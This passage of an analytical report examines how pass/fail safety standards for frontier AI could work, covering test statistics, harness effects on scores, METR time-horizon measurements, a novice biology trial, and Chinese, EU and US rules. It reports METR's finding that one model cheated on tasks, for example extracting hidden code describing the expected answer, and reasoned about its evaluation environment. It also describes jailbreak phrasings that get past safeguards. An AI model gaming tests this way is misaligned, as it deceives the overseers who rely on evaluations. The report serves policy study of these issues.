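| 2,100 (largest collection reviewed) | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

Seven of the eight collections reviewed were large enough to rule out a compliance rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence, but none could rule out a rate of one in 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how many harmful requests people will make. If criminals send a model 100,000 harmful requests a month, a compliance rate of one in 1,000 gives them 100 useful answers each month.

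When nobody in a medical trial suffers a particular side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. AI testers should also ask how thoroughly they looked, because they often use a second AI model to judge the answers. If that model misses half of the harmful answers, 3,000 trials with no detected harm show only that the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.2%.

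The rule of three gives an upper limit, not an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance for drug companies recommends using it to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after approval, which can make them look more common than they are. An AI standard that treated the upper limit as the true rate would likewise penalise a system because its test was small.

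Some methods require fewer trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines testing with mathematical proof. If a proof shows that a program works correctly on all but a thousandth of its inputs, the program can fail on one in a million of the remaining inputs and still meet an overall limit of one failure in a billion. Three million trials are enough to test this. However, Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that exact proofs are impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons, which excludes every frontier model.

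*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate a figure that is certainly below a model's true chance of giving a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so its possible answers form a tree. The method searches first along the branches that seem most likely to end in a harmful answer. A regulator could use it to show that a model fails, because if the calculated figure is over the limit, the true chance must be too. A figure below the limit would not show that the model passes, and the method deals with only one prompt at a time.

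### The choice of software and the treatment of cheating

More trials reduce chance errors, but they do not help if testers disagree about how to run the test. The results of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on a set of games called ARC-AGI-3 show how much such disagreement can matter. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with a baseline from tests on about 500 members of the public.

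ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives two sets of scores, each from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, it kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and could compress long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

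| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but a regulator measuring a dangerous ability would also find that scores depend on how the test is run. If the limit on ARC-AGI-3 were 80%, Astra would be under it in every run with the standard harness and over it in every run with the Provider Adapter. If the limit were 50%, whether Astra exceeded it with the standard harness would depend on the effort setting.

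ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Mixing scores from the two causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

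Testing every model with the same harness is not enough for a safety standard. Attackers will use the best software they can find, so a model that passes with a minimal harness could still be dangerous in practice. Letting developers choose the harness would be worse, because low scores pass a test of dangerous abilities, which gives developers a reason to choose weak software. Independent testers would have to try several harnesses and use the highest score. Even then, the verdict might not last, since someone could write a better harness a month after release.

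Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. It times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long each task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

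In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task properly. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when it left out the runs with cheating, and to over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

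If a standard barred models with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's usual scoring and fail under the other two methods. Even the pass would be doubtful, because 24 hours is well inside the interval from 5 to 40 hours. The drafters could specify in advance how to score cheating, but the right choice depends on what they are worried about. A model that steals an answer has shown some of the skill needed to break into a computer system, but not that it can carry out a long research project. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the drafters would have to specify the wording too.

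METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR could make this case-by-case judgement because it did not have to rely on one number. A strict standard would need a rule for tests that break down, such as treating the system as having failed until someone designs a better test.

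Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

### Whether test scores predict harm

Even a precise score from an agreed procedure may be a poor guide to harm. AI models now do better than experts on written tests of biological knowledge, which suggests they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help people in a real laboratory.

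The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which equipment to use.

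The trial mainly measured how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

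A regulator might want to limit how much a model multiplies novices' success rate. The table shows which limits this result could settle.

| Largest increase allowed | Does the trial show that the models are within the limit? | Does it show that they exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| 1.5 times | No | No |
| 2 times | No | No |
| 3 times | Yes | No |

For the first three limits, the result would depend on who had the burden of proof. The models would pass if the regulator had to show that they exceeded the limit, and fail if their developers had to show that they did not.

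The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI really made no difference, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase was below 1.5 times.

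Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the main result, but it still doesn't establish whether AI's effect exceeds the same limits. Participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. A standard that counted only people who finished would miss this partial progress, which could matter if an attacker had more than eight weeks.

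The results suggest that a pass line based on written tests could produce many false fails. A rule against any model that beats experts on a virology exam would have barred models that gave novices, at most, moderate help in the laboratory. Unlike experts, beginners often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong or incomplete, and the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

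The trial does not show that current models are safe in this respect. It ended in August 2025, and the models and people's skill in using them have improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since attackers might have better tools or more training than the participants. However, the trial provided a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up.

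Running an eight-week trial with thousands of people for every new model is also impractical. A regulator could instead run a large trial occasionally to find out which cheap tests best predict laboratory success, then use those tests to set the pass line until the next trial. This would be slow and expensive, and the relationship between test results and laboratory success might change as models improved, but it would give the pass line a firmer basis than exam results alone.

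### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose a formal pass/fail standard based on statistical testing. In the first stage, a public authority sets the maximum acceptable failure rate and defines the domain, the range of situations in which the system must work. In the second, a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate within that domain. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the maximum acceptable rate.

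The proposal has several strengths. Like Fischhoff's citizens' panel, it separates the choice of an acceptable risk from the technical work, and it makes the authority state that choice publicly. The test requires no access to the model's internals, so an independent laboratory could repeat it and challenge the certificate. Developers also know in advance how much evidence they will need.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The authority adopts aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among causes such as glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each cause counts in proportion to how often drivers encounter it. If glare affects a tenth of driving time and scratches affect a hundredth, the system may fail ten times as often with a scratched lens as in glare, and both use the same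 share of the limit.

Testers then take images that the system classified correctly and make many slightly altered copies of each. For every copy, they record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer. They fit a bell curve to these figures to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if such errors are too rare to appear in the sample. Finally, they average the estimates over all the images and add an allowance for sampling error.

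Levy and Perl call this a proof of concept, and they say that a full validation would require certifying a real system already in use. The sampling allowance shows how far there is to go. It comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, under which the allowance is

√(ln(1/α) / 2n),

where n is the number of images and α is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Even for a system with an estimated failure rate of zero, proving a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or more than two billion billion. The limit also applies to each hour of driving, while the test measures failures per altered image, so someone would have to convert one into the other.

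The method's mathematical guarantee also depends on the results fitting a bell curve, and they often do not when testers add random typing errors to the text they give a language model. The estimates can still be close. In one comparison, the method estimated that a model would give a stable answer 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters if the limit is 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

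Levy and Perl suggest that if the curve does not fit, the authority could switch to a similar domain where it does, for example by replacing whole words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. The mathematics would then work, but the certificate would cover whatever was convenient to test, which might not be what users type.

General-purpose models pose larger problems. Unlike a braking system, they have no defined use and no complete list of ways to fail. People also disagree about which of a model's answers count as failures, whereas everyone agrees that a braking system fails if it misses a pedestrian. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, tools and the other systems it connects to. The authority would have to define a domain that included tools nobody had built yet. Jackson and colleagues add that language models can fail in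 ways that hide the error, so a tester looking at the answer might not recognise the failure.

Deliberate misuse is harder still to test for because, unlike accidental hazards such as glare on a camera, an attacker will keep looking for a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in a million ways of phrasing a request. Testers who tried 3,000 random phrasings would have a 0.3% chance of finding one that worked. Once an attacker had found one and posted it online, anyone could use it to get past the safeguards every time. The failure rate for random phrasings would still be one in a million, but it would no longer be a good measure of the danger.

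Levy and Perl accept that their method measures only accidental failures within the chosen domain and does not cover malicious attacks. Testers could replace the random phrasings with attempts by skilled attackers, but the result would then apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

The two-stage approach is more promising for AI products with a narrow purpose. A company that uses a model to answer questions about train tickets could test it on a random sample of real customers' messages, and the authority could set a limit on how often the model gives the wrong fare. The first stage is still useful for frontier models because it requires the authority to state what failure rate it would accept, even if nobody can yet prove that a model meets it.

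### Safety margins and false fails

Supporters of a pass/fail standard can reply that a safety margin, like the buffers Caputo and colleagues recommend, can allow for these errors. If it is good enough for 90% of a model's answers to be acceptable, the regulator could require a score of 95%. The table shows how often three models would pass with and without a margin.

| Test | True rate 88% | True rate 92% | True rate 95% |
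|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, pass line 90% | 33% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 questions, pass line 95% | 2% | 18% | 62% |
| 1,000 questions, pass line 91% | Under 1% | 89% | Over 99% |

The margin does what its supporters claim, since the unacceptable model now passes only 2% of the time. But the model with a true rate of 92%, which is good enough, fails 82% of the time, and even the one with a rate of 95% fails more than a third of the time. As with the simulated networks, a longer test reduces both kinds of error. A test of 1,000 questions with a margin of only one percentage point gives better results for all three models.

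When the limit is very low, a test is more likely to fail systems that meet it. A rule that required 3,000 trials without a single failure would enforce a failure rate limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail the test 78% of the time. A system with a rate of 0.01% would still fail it 26% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a failure rate almost 60 times lower than the limit.

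The statistical method can also add a hidden margin. To meet a 5% failure limit with 90% confidence, a system that never fails needs 45 trials under the exact method in *CORE-RL*, but 461 under Hoeffding's inequality. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their bound is conservative and that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. A regulator might accept this for a risk such as an engineered pandemic, where a false pass could do far more harm than a false fail, but it would be harder to justify for ordinary fraud.

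Margins work best against chance errors because statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be, which nobody can do for errors caused by a poor choice of harness or a disagreement about cheating. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 24 times its lowest. If a regulator considered a time horizon of 40 hours acceptable and wanted a margin that covered that range, it would have to set the pass line at about 1 hour 40 minutes. That would have barred GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

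If an exam measures knowledge that novices can't use in a laboratory, adding a margin by lowering the permitted score will bar more models without necessarily stopping the ones that help attackers most. Counting break-ins on simulated company networks avoids some of this problem, because the test resembles the harm. The regulator could keep the software the same across tests, count any successful break-in however the model achieved it, and add networks until chance errors were small, but it would still need a margin to allow for attackers with better tools.

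## General standards in AI law and regulation

None of the main AI laws in China, the European Union or the United States sets a pass/fail standard for the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. China's standards come closest, with numerical pass marks for chatbots' answers. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to manage those models' risks, and developers who sign its Code of Practice write their own acceptance criteria. US states mostly require developers to publish their safety procedures and follow them.

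A law can require developers to test a model without requiring the model to pass. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which compares countries' rules, has separate indicators for whether the law requires an assessment before deployment and whether it requires approval, a licence or a filing. Where the law requires only an assessment, a developer can release a model that did badly on it.

### China's pass marks

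China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains, Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots and image generators.

The Interim Measures contain no pass mark. The pass marks are in two technical documents, both titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in English. TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, released the first in February 2024. The second is a 2025 national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Both use the same main tests.

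| Test | Smallest question bank allowed | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Is the training data acceptable? (checked by people) | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
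| Is the training data acceptable? (checked by software) | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. People check one sample of the model's answers and software checks another, and at least 90% of the answers in each sample must be acceptable. The developer must update the question banks at least once a month.

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the first two tests but fail the third, which limits unnecessary refusals. The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot block every sensitive topic. A standard for frontier AI could include a similar test, because a model that refused to discuss computer security at all would do well on a cyberattack test but be useless to people who defend networks.

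Eight of the 31 risks concern "socialist core values", ranging from inciting subversion of the state to promoting violence or pornography. Another nine are types of discrimination. The others include breaches of copyright and privacy, harm to someone's health, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. TC260 also told developers in 2024 to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these, and none has its own entry among the 31 risks in either document.

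The pass mark also lets good answers on one subject make up for bad answers on another. Suppose a developer's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of those. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that test's bank were about terrorism, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and the model could answer all 12 and still refuse 96% of the sample. This is another reason to set a separate limit for each catastrophic risk.

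### Who runs the Chinese test and what failing means

Under the 2024 document, developers could test their own models or hire an outside agency. For self-tests, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report. The report stated whether the service met each requirement. A developer that missed one had to explain why, and could argue that another measure was just as effective or describe its plan for meeting the requirement later. The overall conclusion was then that the service "partially" met the requirements, a result between pass and fail.

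The 2025 standard is stricter in form. Under its assessment methods, a model is "compliant" on output safety only if it achieves every expected result, so a score of 89% on the first test makes it "non-compliant" however well it does on the others. But the standard is officially a recommended one and depends on the filing system for its force. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it into English, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

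Filing means registering a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, the CAC may take down a public AI service that has not completed filing, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content.

In 2024, scholars disagreed about whether this process amounted to a licence. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. They said it was much closer to licensing than the wording of the Interim Measures suggests. A company gives officials test accounts before launch, the officials try the model, and the company keeps retraining it until the officials are satisfied. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) likewise describes a substantive review with repeated testing and consultation, whereas ordinary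 algorithms get only a procedural check.

One of the lawyers said that it was not really possible to fail. A company whose model does not pass adjusts it and tries again, although some companies may repeat this for a long time. Failing therefore means delay, and the length of the delay depends partly on the officials' judgement. There is no official account of what they test, and the government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many models were held back or whether those models were worse than the ones that passed.

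Officials make these decisions often. By August 2024, 190 models had completed filing. The total reached 796 services by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and 988 by the end of June, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, an average increase of 48 a month. A written standard therefore saves far more work than it would for a regulator that dealt only with frontier systems. Even so, a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting thorough reviews to high-risk models.

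### What the Chinese standards have achieved

Companies may face a harder test than the documents require. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, the regulator wanted companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, 10 to 35 times the written minimum of 2,000. A developer that prepared only the minimum could therefore have fallen short of what the regulator wanted, which makes the standard less predictable than a fixed standard should be.

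Companies also prepare for the test. Telecom Live's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays another Wall Street Journal report about agencies that train chatbots to satisfy the regulator. This training may make a chatbot safer, or it may only improve its answers to the kinds of questions officials are likely to choose. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. If the final test uses very similar questions, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

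Many Chinese services also rely on filters outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied five of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2025 they sent each service 80 politically sensitive queries in English and two forms of written Chinese, and repeated each test five times. Four services blocked certain queries very consistently before the model could respond. Filters that checked the model's answers were much less consistent, and sometimes an almost complete answer reached the user's computer before the service hid it.

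The 2025 standard applies its 90% mark to the model's original output, before other processing. If officials tested the service through an ordinary user account, the test would probably include the filters, so a developer could do well even if the model itself was below the mark. The difference matters most for models that people can download. Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. A frontier standard that counted filters as safeguards would likewise have to treat an open-weight model as if it had no filters.

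The evidence on the safety of Chinese chatbots is mixed. Researchers outside China told Woo that these chatbots often produce less violent and pornographic material than American ones and are less likely to encourage self-harm. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Woo that they can be easier to trick into giving dangerous information when the user writes in English. *China’s AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study in which Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately.

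These results fit the view that developers improve what the regulator measures and pay less attention to the rest, but they do not prove it. Chinese companies must also obey other censorship laws, and they train their models partly on an internet the government has already censored.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese rules also do not cover AI agents, which act for their users by running programs or spending money. It notes that a comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023 but has not been enacted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that the existing system could nevertheless be a foundation for dealing with more severe threats. That system already gives a regulator access to models before release and the power to keep them off the market. The hard part would be replacing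 a list of unacceptable statements with a test of dangerous abilities.

According to Woo, people familiar with the Chinese government's thinking say it does not want to regulate too much, for fear of falling behind the United States.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets no safety pass mark for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack, but it sets no limit on how much risk may remain. Providers also do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

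Even the class of models is partly open-ended. A model can be presumed to belong to it based on training compute, but the Commission can also designate a model after weighing criteria such as its size, abilities and number of business users. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, found it unclear what would lead the Commission to do so, apart from a model's size and number of business users.

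Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Safety and Security chapter requires a company to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The company must define measurable tiers, based on the model's capabilities, for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company can add other measures, such as estimates of risk. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

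A signatory may release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. This is close to a pass/fail rule, except that the developer sets the standard and decides whether the model meets it.

The company must also leave a safety margin. The chapter lists three things the margin should allow for: changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment; weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out all the model's abilities; and the chance that safeguards will fail or people will get round them. The chapter does not specify how large the margin should be.

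Suppose a company decides that a model is unacceptable if it can break into more than 25 of 500 simulated networks, and its model breaks into 18. The company might estimate that its testers missed 3 and that better tools will add 6 more within a year, for a total of 27. That is over the limit, so the company would need more safeguards. A rival with the same limit and test result might add only 3 for missed networks and better tools combined, arrive at 21, and release its model. A third company could set its limit at 50. The Commission could challenge any of these choices as unjustified, but the Code gives no number to compare them with.

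### What the Commission can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model or order the provider to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

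These powers let the Commission stop a model after a case-by-case finding, usually once people are using it. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a new model around the time of release. The report may allow the Commission to act quickly, but it is not an application for approval.

The Commission could still create something like a pass line through its decisions. If it found one company's limit on cyberattacks too lenient, other companies would probably treat the finding as applying to them. The open duty would then be partly a rule, as in Korobkin's example of the unheated flat.

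European standards bodies could also set a pass/fail threshold. Once the Commission has approved a technical standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can claim a presumption of legal compliance. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that this shifts the burden of proof, because the company no longer has to defend its own method in detail. A threshold in such a standard would be optional in theory, but a company that ignored it would have to justify its own approach.

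Bisconti and Galisai think general AI standards should define how to test systems and leave numerical thresholds to separate standards for each sector, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. When nobody knows the right threshold, they suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

This argument is strong for accuracy, which matters more in some jobs than in others, but weaker for abilities that are dangerous whoever the customer is. A model that can break into company networks threatens those companies whether its developer sells it to hospitals or to shops. A standard for that ability could itself be a kind of sector standard, with a threshold based on the harm instead of the customer's business.

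### Reasonable care and published procedures in US states

US states have considered open-ended duties, such as a ban on unreasonable risk, and procedural duties, which require a company to write down how it manages risk and follow that plan.

| Law or bill | Status | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it |
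| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Amended before taking effect | Do not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model |

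SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. But it did not specify how probable such an attack had to be for the risk to be unreasonable. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, changed this to "reasonable care" after AI companies objected, because that term was more familiar in American law.

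Courts have long experience deciding what counts as reasonable. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one at the time, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Under the same principle, an AI developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary guidelines, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have some legal force because they could help a court decide what was reasonable.

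The weakness of the reasonable care standard is that people may learn what it requires only after harm has occurred, as the tugboat's owner did after the cargo sank. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general act against an imminent threat to public safety as well as actual harm, but a developer with a borderline model would still have had to guess how a court would judge it. If the model broke into six of 500 simulated networks, neither the developer nor the attorney general could have determined from the bill whether that result was acceptable.

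Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto message for SB 1047 that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections are about which systems the bill covered. A test of dangerous abilities would partly answer the first, because it could cover any model that might have those abilities, whatever it cost to train. Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, which is a reason to be careful about setting a numerical threshold too early.

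The following year, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which directly banned deploying AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, but left "unreasonable" undefined. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments made companies' duties more predictable and similar in both states, but they also removed New York's clearest legal ground for stopping a dangerous release.

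SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities and how they review safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The state does not set the thresholds, but a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives a voluntary pass line some legal force.

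Penalizing companies for breaking their own safety promises gives them a reason to make those promises vague. A company that promises not to release any model above a certain score can be caught breaking its promise, while one that promises to "consider" the score probably cannot. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public may learn of the change only after the model is released. A penalty of $1 million is small for a company that expects to earn billions from a new model.

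Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI developers or their models. Early versions gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A certifier could set a pass line and update it faster than a legislature could. But developers would choose among certifiers, so a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one unless the state checked them closely. Kierans and colleagues also favour linking certification to limits on liability, and point to the US nuclear industry, where a 1957 law caps what operators must pay after an accident. Such a cap limits the developer's liability without reducing the harm, so certification would have to be hard to earn.

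Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits, in which an auditor can discover that a company skipped a test or misreported a score. But if the law sets no pass/fail standard, the auditor can only check whether the company followed its own framework. A developer that set a very loose limit and stayed within it could receive a clean report.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has heard proposals for pass/fail tests since at least May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate committee. He proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, and specific tests that a model would have to pass before deployment. One test would check whether the model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. In May 2025, however, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

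Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for AI in 2023. In September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part in the testing to deploy a system, or pay at least $1 million a day, but the system would not have to reach a particular score. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

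That order would let Congress see test results from many systems before deciding where to set the passing threshold. But during those first years, the department might find a system alarming and have no clear standard for refusing it. Congress could reduce this problem by adding a temporary power to delay a release while officials investigated.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a much weaker accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would break no law.

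The draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would let the government block dangerous models, whereas a licensing law would require government approval before release. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was after the laboratory trial of novices. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to run a larger trial or add safeguards before releasing the model. If the government instead had to prove an imminent danger, the developer could release the model in the meantime. Even if legislators cannot agree on a passing threshold, they still have to decide whether developers may release models when the evidence is unclear.

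## What companies did when models reached their thresholds

Since 2023, most of the leading AI developers have published capability thresholds for their own models, which work something like a pass/fail standard. Some models have since come close to these thresholds or crossed them. In most cases the developer wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to do, so these cases are better evidence about thresholds companies set for themselves than about a regulator's standard.

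### The promise made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced. AGORA, a database of AI policies, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies would go ahead with a model only if they judged the remaining risk to be below their thresholds. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

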